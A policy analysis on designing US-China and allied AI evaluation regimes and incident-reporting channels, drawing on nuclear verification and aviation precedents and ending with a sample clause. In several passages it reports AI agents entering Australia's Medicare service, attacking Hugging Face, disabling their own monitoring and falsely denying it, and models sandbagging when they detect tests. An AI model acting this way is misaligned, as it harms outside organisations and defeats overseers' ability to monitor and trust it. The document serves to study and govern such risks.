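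## Evaluation regimes that do not look like foreign control

A compute limit restricts the computing power that goes into a model, and it weakens as developers learn to get more from the same amount. An evaluation regime tests what the finished model can do. It should be easier to win support for testing than for a cap, because nobody has to switch off a chip. But legislators will ask whose officials are examining a company's most valuable product. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

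### Five choices

Drafters have to make five choices, each with an option that keeps national officials in charge and an option that an opponent could fairly call foreign control.

| Choice | Keeps national officials in charge | Looks like foreign control |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Each government lists its own, using an agreed threshold | Foreign officials pick them |
| Which dangers? | A short list that every party already fears | An open list that others can add to |
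| Who runs the tests? | The country's own testers | Foreign staff inside the company |
| Who sees the results? | The home government sees everything and partners get a summary | A rival gets the full results, the test questions or the model |
| What follows a bad result? | The home government must tell its partners and act under its own law | A foreign body blocks the release |

The list of dangers should be short, because if any party could add to it, an American senator would ask whether Beijing might test American models for their political opinions.

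Whether the regime changes anything depends mostly on what happens after a bad result. If a bad result has no consequences, the agreement is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. If foreign officials can stop a release, no American president could defend the agreement, and probably no Chinese leader would want to. A middle option is to require the home government to report the result and its response. Suppose the parties set a threshold of 20 out of 50 hacking tasks (a number invented for illustration), and an American model completes 30. Washington would have ten days to tell its partners that the model had crossed the threshold and what the government had done about it. The president could still say that only Americans decide what American companies release.

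### The Joint Verification Experiment

The closest precedent comes from nuclear weapons, which governments guard even more carefully than AI models. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the force of each other's nuclear explosions on each other's territory without learning how the bombs worked.

The treaty they were trying to rescue, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, was already 14 years old. Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it on 3 July 1974, and it limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 28 May 1976 set the same limit for each explosion for civil purposes, such as excavation. Nixon had proposed a stricter limit of 100 kilotons, but Kissinger raised it when the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Both governments said they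 were complying, yet the US Senate approved neither treaty until 1990.

American sceptics doubted the measurements. Each country estimated the size of the other's tests from abroad, using the seismic waves that an explosion sends through the earth. The American method would usually put a 150-kiloton test somewhere between 75 and 300 kilotons. It also consistently overestimated explosions outside Nevada, because its formula came largely from tests there, where hot rock weakens the waves. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. It overestimated Soviet tests too, but American officials corrected for only about half of this error, and from 1981 they repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

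Better data would have removed much of the error. The two sides had promised to exchange data on the yields of some past tests and the geology of their test sites, but only when they ratified the treaty. Senators who wanted reliable measurements before they voted therefore could not get this data until after ratification.

Presidents had their own reasons for not pursuing the treaties. Carter wanted a complete test ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to anything less. Reagan opposed a complete ban and said he was dissatisfied with seismic methods. He wanted the Soviets to accept CORRTEX, an American technique in which technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb, lower a cable into it and time how fast the shock wave crushes the cable.

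The two governments agreed in December 1987 to try the methods out on real explosions, and signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured each explosion. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to try out the methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. One participant told the paper that the Americans had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before.

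In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, but the State Department insisted that the test complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the distant seismic instruments Washington distrusted had measured 140. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the American reading fell within the method's normal margin of error, so it didn't show a violation. But American officials had for years treated similar uncertainty as evidence against the Soviets.

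Both governments had something to tell people at home. In a statement of 14 September, the White House announced that the experiment had proved "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). Moscow could say that its own instruments had measured correctly and that an American test had needed the benefit of the doubt.

### What the experiment changed

On 1 June 1990, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules for two treaties limiting nuclear explosions. Each side could take its own on-site measurements of any of the other's tests above 50 kilotons and inspect the site of any above 35. The Senate approved both treaties that September with no votes against, and Voteview lists the count on the 1976 treaty as 98 to 0.

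The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) that better knowledge of Soviet geology, new analysis and on-site measurements had lowered American estimates of the size of past Soviet tests, and that it could rule out any major violation. Cheating had also become much harder, because a violator would now have to make a large explosion look like one of 35 kilotons, instead of 150, to escape inspection.

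The committee could not tell whether the Soviets had committed a few slight violations, and expected that slight ones could still go unnoticed. A 300-kiloton test in a huge underground cavity might look like a permitted one, although digging the cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee also expected Soviet spies to exploit the visits, and complained that nobody had finished assessing that risk. Despite these doubts, it endorsed the monitoring and asked for money and time to prepare for Soviet inspectors.

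The people who had met seem to have changed their minds the most. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the Russian weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin recalled an American at Semipalatinsk telling his hosts that he had imagined Soviet people quite differently. Laboratories in the two countries later worked together.

The experiment did not persuade people whose real objection was to the limits. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about measurement to put off a complete test ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured a ban and had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But an official who had just left Reagan's Pentagon wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as an advantage, because time spent on it made a complete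 ban easier to resist. The White House had also turned down a proposal to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that it lacked Soviet data.

The 1990 vote was easy partly because the treaties required little by then. Both countries had kept at least roughly to the 150-kiloton limit since 1976, and more accurate missiles had made very large warheads less important. AI negotiators can expect joint measurement to help persuade sceptics who doubt the facts. Before paying for an experiment, they should ask those sceptics in writing what result would change their vote.

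### Tests that governments already run

Allied governments already share testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* announced the new name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The new name drops "safety", which may make membership easier to defend in Washington under Trump.

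The first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes resembled a small Joint Verification Experiment. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, so no company had secrets at stake. The network had the teams record every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, to see how these choices affected the scores.

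Such choices matter as much as the Nevada rock did. For example, American testers might find that a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, while Chinese testers find that it completes 25. One team may be hiding something, or the Americans may have allowed ten attempts at each task and the Chinese only one.

Two later exercises tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages, and how agents handled fraud, sensitive information and cybersecurity. The United States is not on the published list of participants for either. In July 2026 the members finished their first shared guidance for outside evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

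The EU has gone much further on its own. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand a general-purpose model for testing, fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and restrict its sale, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for everything the company's own employees can reach, including the weights and source code, and tell the company to switch off any logs of the testers' activity. Switching off the logs keeps the company from learning what the tests contain, but an American critic could describe it as foreign officials using America's best models unwatched.

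In practice the Commission prefers to start with technical talks. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission disclosed in October that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after their agents had broken into outside organisations and the documents the companies volunteered had proved insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could begin this month. Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the responsible office is understaffed and underfunded.

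American testing is mostly voluntary. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June executive order invited companies to offer early access and called for a classified process to measure hacking ability, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Negotiators will struggle to share a classified test. Six companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December under a nonbinding accord with the administration, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

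*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards before the company uses or releases them |
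| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. But Republicans sponsored an earlier FRONTIER Act with independent audits in July, so outside testing has had some support in both parties.

The power to block a release is also the most disputed point domestically. OpenAI has backed compulsory federal tests but thinks regulators should not decide what companies may deploy, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar plan because it would let developers release a model if CAISI missed a testing deadline. Under such a plan, a government could weaken the tests just by underfunding the testers.

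### Duties that companies already have

An international commitment is easiest for a government to make when domestic law already requires its companies to comply. By then the companies have failed to stop the law, the testers have a budget, and no single firm can put the country in breach by refusing access. The nuclear test limits of 1974 and 1976 show the advantage. When the US Senate approved inspections in 1990, the weapons laboratories had already worked under the limit for 14 years.

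The EU could promise now to test advanced models. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public, though much of the assessment concerns what the chatbot may say. An American president could promise only to ask companies to submit their models for testing. The SAFE AI Act would change that if Congress passed it, but most of its measures would start 18 months later. If it passed in the spring of 2027, it would take full effect in the autumn of 2028, during a presidential election.

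Such an agreement would change little at home, but each government would gain the other's promise and a way to compare results. Each would mainly be giving up the freedom to repeal its testing law, and a careful sceptic will notice that. A clause letting each country replace its law with an equally strict one would partly answer that complaint.

### Three models

Governments could combine these choices in three main ways.

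| Model | Claim in Washington | Claim in Beijing | Claim in Brussels | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods, national testing | "Americans test American models." | "No foreigner touches a Chinese model." | "The world uses methods we helped to write." | "They are marking their own homework." |
| Mutual recognition of results | "One American test opens the European market." | "Our tests count as much as America's." | "No untested model reaches Europeans." | "We have left our safety to somebody else's examiners." |
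| A joint or neutral testing body | "We can see what China's models do." | "China has an equal seat." | "Independent scientists run the tests." | "Foreign officials are inside our companies." |

**Shared methods with national testing** is the easiest option to win support for, and it fits the exchange of practices that several American specialists already recommend. The R Street Institute raises a strong objection, which is that the Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme while other members held back. Testing each other's released models would reduce this risk. Americans can already download and check many Chinese models, but China cannot do the same with the leading American ones, so Beijing should gain more from an exchange. Neither side, though, could check models the other had not released.

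**Mutual recognition** suits the United States and the EU better than the United States and China, because few US senators would accept a Chinese certificate as proof that a Chinese model is safe. Even friendly governments need time to put it into practice. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019.

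For AI, the first dispute would be over who counts as independent. When the European Commission assesses an expert's independence, it considers any contract between the expert and a developer in at least the previous 12 months. An auditor OpenAI hires this December could therefore have trouble qualifying as independent in the EU.

A joint body would answer the complaint about self-assessment, but it faces practical and political problems. Chemical inspectors ask whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Uppsala University (2026) adds that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Managed access could protect company secrets from such a body, but it wouldn't help recruit staff. Trump has also told the United Nations that he rejects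 anything of the kind.

The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment suggests a simpler answer to the complaint that each country would be marking its own homework. American and Chinese testers could meet for a few weeks, run the same tests on the same downloadable models and explain any differences, while each country went on testing its own unreleased models. Neither leader would have to defend a permanent institution. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who cite the experiment, think that rivals may be able to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols.

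### When the tests are wrong

A model may fail a test only because the testers did not give it the right instructions, enough attempts or the software it needed. The network's guidance addresses this problem, but no procedure can prove that a model lacks an ability. Testers can treat each score as the least a model can do, retest when techniques improve, and set the threshold for action well below the level they consider dangerous. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two margin of error in measuring nuclear tests because they thought they would still detect a Soviet programme of cheating, and that a single hidden test would gain Moscow little. That reasoning applies poorly to AI if one missed ability could do great harm.

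Experiments have shown that advanced models can often recognise a test, and that some then act more cautiously or perform below their ability. Models can also take unauthorised actions during tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions this year by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models in controlled hacking tests. These British tests of American models gave Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, evidence to cite to Chinese readers. After the attack on Hugging Face, any joint testing needs agreed rules for containing the model, because an escape during a visit would discredit the leader who had permitted it.

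Testers can reduce the first problem by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and by watching how it behaves after release. To measure how often testers fail, each country could train a model to conceal a harmless skill, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle, and challenge the other's testers to find it. Like the explosions of known size that seismologists wanted, these trials would show both governments how far to trust a clean report.

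Sharing tests can spread dangerous knowledge too. A good set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one, and a government's hacking tests may reveal which weaknesses it knows about. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators publish their purpose and methods but withhold the sensitive questions. The 1990 negotiators went further, requiring devices that limited what the measuring equipment could pick up. AI testers could exchange only a yes or no on whether a model crossed each agreed threshold and keep the transcripts in their own countries.

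Tests for loss of control are the safest to share first because they reveal little about weapons. They check, for instance, whether an agent tries to leave its test environment or works around an order to stop. Xi has already called for keeping AI under human control, and Trump could say that American officials were checking that Chinese systems obey their operators. Testers would still have to keep some test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

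## Incident reporting that governments will use

Even good tests will miss some dangerous abilities, and some failures will happen during testing, so governments also need to tell each other when something goes wrong. Governments have often hidden accidents that their neighbours badly needed to know about, even though reporting looks like the easiest concession a drafter can ask for. It doesn't require anyone to switch off a chip, admit an inspector or delay a product, and an American president could agree to it without the Senate.

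### Why governments stay silent

A government that reports an accident immediately faces blame and other harms, while most of the benefit goes to others. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for almost three days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

Reporting can also cost a country money. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the World Health Organization about a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that they were punishing the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

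AI adds a secrecy problem, because a report about a runaway agent reveals what the agent can do and perhaps which government agency was running it. A rival might also cite the report to justify sanctions, and the victims' lawyers might quote it in court.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 points in embarrassment and trade by admitting an incident, and 25 points if caught hiding it. If the chance of getting caught is 30 percent, hiding the incident loses 7.5 points on average, so the government keeps quiet. Reporting becomes the better choice if that chance rises above 40 percent, or if it stays the same and the loss from reporting falls below 7.5 points.

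Radiation crosses borders and sets off alarms, so a government that hides a nuclear accident is likely to be caught. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim may notice but not know whose agent it was. If a model deceives its developers inside their own data centre, no foreign government will see it. Drafters of AI agreements therefore have to rely mostly on making it less damaging for governments to report incidents.

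### What earlier agreements did about blame

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before SALT I was signed. It bans specific acts, such as simulating an attack by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. The navies also promised to report collisions and other incidents to each other through their naval attachés, and to meet every year to review them.

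The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has no penalties and no procedure for deciding who was at fault. Officers from the two navies compared their evidence in private, and each navy dealt with its own captains. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in 1974. Better overall relations probably caused some of that fall. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, when little other military contact survived.

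Governments wrote the nuclear agreement much faster. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. When an accident may affect other countries, the government must notify them "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the accident's time, place and nature. It can mark further information as confidential. The convention leaves out liability for damage, which would have taken years to negotiate. A second convention, adopted the same day, covers help for a country that has an accident.

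Japan notified the agency of the Fukushima accident on the day of the tsunami in March 2011. It could hardly have hidden the accident, so the case shows little about willingness to report. A better test came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, at levels too low to hurt anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia's state nuclear company denied any leak, and no government has accepted responsibility.

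The wording gave Russia a defence even if the ruthenium was its own. The duty covers only releases that could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state, and the convention does not define that phrase.

Aviation has the most developed rules on blame. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes must quickly notify the countries of its registration, operator, designer and manufacturer, and each may send a representative to the investigation. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent more accidents, and investigators may not assign blame or liability. Courts and police can still do so separately. American law goes further and bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits.

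The United States also protects individuals who report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names and does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, will usually waive its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

This system works badly when the government itself caused the disaster. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran on 8 January 2020, blamed a technical fault for three days, and did not send the flight recorders to France for analysis until July. Drafters of an AI incident clause should expect honest reports of accidents but very few honest reports of deliberate acts.

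### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described the system as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said that chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, were not up for negotiation. The Chinese readout listed AI among the subjects discussed but did not mention the proposal.

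Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. That explains why both governments' lists from the summit refer to a "next" exchange. It also means that finance and trade officials, rather than people who could judge a technical report, started the channel.

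The White House published its results from the summit five days after the Manhattan talks, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day. Each included one sentence about a channel for AI incidents. In the Chinese version, the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American sentence uses a different name for the technology but is otherwise almost the same.

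The agreed text is weaker than the American proposal. Bessent wanted the two sides to notify each other, but they promised only to set up a channel, so a government could comply without ever using it. They also dropped the national security threshold without replacing it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

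The two governments then described the arrangement to different audiences. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase suggests criminals and hostile governments more than laboratory accidents. On 28 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the dialogue alongside China's call for a UN-centred system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Michael Kratsios had just told Americans that the dialogue must not become global governance. Both governments can keep describing the dialogue in these ways only while the channel has no institution behind it.

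On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September he had described the trigger as a national security event, whoever caused it, but by November it was a serious incident involving models from a government's own country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a port, the two triggers could lead to different decisions about reporting it.

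The same article reported that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information.

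By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was running. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November does not mention it, though the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The delay does not prove that either side has lost interest, because their Board of Trade also took months to start. The two governments agreed in May to create it, and it first met, by video, on 13 November, according to Ng. Companies also press for results on tariffs, but not on an incident channel.

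### Rules that companies already face

A government can pass on only what it knows, so an international duty to report depends on domestic ones.

| Rule | Who tells whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI developers tell the state's emergency services office | Theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so clearly raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
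| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers tell a state office | Much the same | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models tell the Commission's AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or basic rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. | "Without undue delay" in the law. The code allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for cyber breaches. |
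| The OECD's common reporting framework (2025) | Anyone, voluntarily | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | None |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offers a voluntary standard reporting form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it. Such a form would let governments compare reports.

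Each reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so a company that reviews its logs three months late can still report on time.

### Testing the rules on OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of these cases, in June, a model entered parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public, during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

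The Australian government did not learn of OpenAI's Medicare breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable", although he thought its direct effects were minor.

The next table shows how the American and European rules would have applied to this and three other incidents if all the rules had been in force. The answers are judgements, since no court or regulator has ruled on these cases.

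| What the agents did | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the Medicare service | Probably no report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion | Perhaps, as a cyber breach, within 5 days |
| Attacked Hugging Face and other targets unprompted | Probably no report, for the same reasons | Probably, as a cyber breach |
| Weakened their own safety monitoring, after which one falsely denied it | Perhaps, if the company decides that catastrophic risk had clearly risen | Probably no report, since nobody outside suffered harm |
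| Leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users | No report | Perhaps. Privacy law also has a 72-hour deadline if Europeans' data leaked. |

The American states' rules are best at catching deception inside a company, and the European rules are best at catching harm to outsiders. Under both, the company first decides whether an incident must be reported. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI said the weakened monitoring could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. If the behavior was benign, OpenAI would have had nothing to report in California. Lawyers could also argue that the EU's rules do not cover a model still in testing.

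California's law would have sent the company's report to an office in Sacramento, and Europe's would have sent it to one in Brussels. Neither office would have had a duty to warn the Australian government, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have changed that. An international agreement that borrows from these laws also has to require any government that receives a company's report to warn the affected country.

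### A sample clause

This draft is for two governments, but others could join. The numbers are starting points for bargaining.

1. Triggers. A party will alert the other when it has good reason to believe that an AI system run from its territory has, without any government's order:
   - entered or disrupted a computer system in the other's territory without permission
   - gone on acting on outside networks for more than 24 hours after its operator tried to stop it
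   - helped someone attempt a biological or chemical attack
2. Deadline. Each party will require its companies to report such events to it within 24 hours of discovery, and will alert the other party within 24 hours after that. It will send a fuller account within 15 days.
3. Content. The alert will give the time, the systems that the AI reached, what it was doing, whether it has stopped, and a technical contact who can answer questions. Neither party has to disclose model weights, source code, training methods or customers' names.
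4. Confidentiality. The receiving party will use the alert only to protect people and systems. It will not publish the alert without consent, but it may warn anyone in danger.
5. No admission of fault. An alert does not admit fault or a breach of law. Neither party will use it as evidence in court or as grounds for a sanction, though each may act on what it learned in other ways.
6. Help in return. The receiving party will acknowledge the alert within two hours, share any traces it has of the same system, and give technical help on request. It will ask for an explanation before retaliating, unless it has to act at once to stop the harm.
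7. Practice and review. The parties will exchange a test message every month. Once a year their technical officials will meet in private to go through the alerts and update the triggers.

The words "without any government's order" exclude espionage and military operations from the reporting requirement, because security services in both countries would block a clause that required them to report their own hacking. A government could therefore launch an attack and then send an alert calling it an accident. The alert would commit that government to stop the system and answer questions, which would be awkward for an attacker, but the receiving government should still keep its defences up.

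The list leaves out stolen model weights, which the American and European rules cover in some form. Washington would often suspect Beijing of the theft and would be reluctant to begin by telling it what was missing. The list also leaves out openly available models that people run in other countries, because the developer and its government can't see what those users do.

The fifth item is the hardest to deliver, because a president can promise that his officials won't use an alert against China but can't stop Congress from writing a sanctions bill about it. Confidentiality helps only if few people read the alerts, so committee leaders will want a private briefing. It is worth offering, because senators who first hear of an incident from a newspaper will assume that the channel exists to hide incidents.

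The side that sends the alert gets most of the help, which reduces the downside of reporting. A company may learn how its agent got out from traces on the victim's computers, and the promise to ask before retaliating protects the sender from the mistake LaRoche described.

### What each leader could say

An American president could tell Congress, "If a Chinese AI breaks into an American hospital, Beijing has to tell us within two days of finding out, and no foreign official gets inside an American company." Xi could tell the party leadership, "America must now warn us when its systems get out of control." Both statements are true under the draft, and neither would embarrass the other leader. If Australia joined, its prime minister would only need to say that Washington would call within days.

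The clause trusts China to report on itself, as opponents would point out. The best argument for it is that it makes silence easier to punish. If American investigators trace a break-in to a Chinese company that plainly knew about it, and China sent no alert, Washington can point to a broken promise as well as the break-in. The investigators would be looking for intruders anyway, so the United States gives up none of its own defences by agreeing.

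### How a vague trigger empties the clause

Suppose nervous officials replace the list in item 1 with "serious incidents that may affect national security", which is close to what Bessent first proposed. An American official then considers a version of the Medicare case in which China is the victim. The agent read statistics but took no patient records, and it has stopped. The official decides in good faith that the incident was not serious and sends no alert. A Chinese official reaches the same view about an agent that wandered into an American county's tax website. After a year, neither side has sent an alert or broken its word, and opponents in both capitals can easily ask what the channel is for.

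A dispute is also likely, because the wording fails the test for safe ambiguity. The victim of an incident will usually consider it more serious than the country where it originated does. If the county finds the intrusion first, Americans will say that Beijing hid an attack.

Drafters can also require too many reports, for example by asking for one after every unauthorised act. OpenAI alone had 19 published cases by mid-October. If the United States filed dozens of alerts and China filed two or three, critics could say both that American AI is out of control and that China is hiding its failures, and the more open country would look worse for being open. Requiring reports only when an incident has a victim in another country would produce fewer of them, and the victim could check some.

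Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami this month. They could agree there on just one of the three triggers, a cross-border break-in, which is the easiest to define and has already happened to Australia. They could also name the two offices that will answer and send the first test message before they leave.
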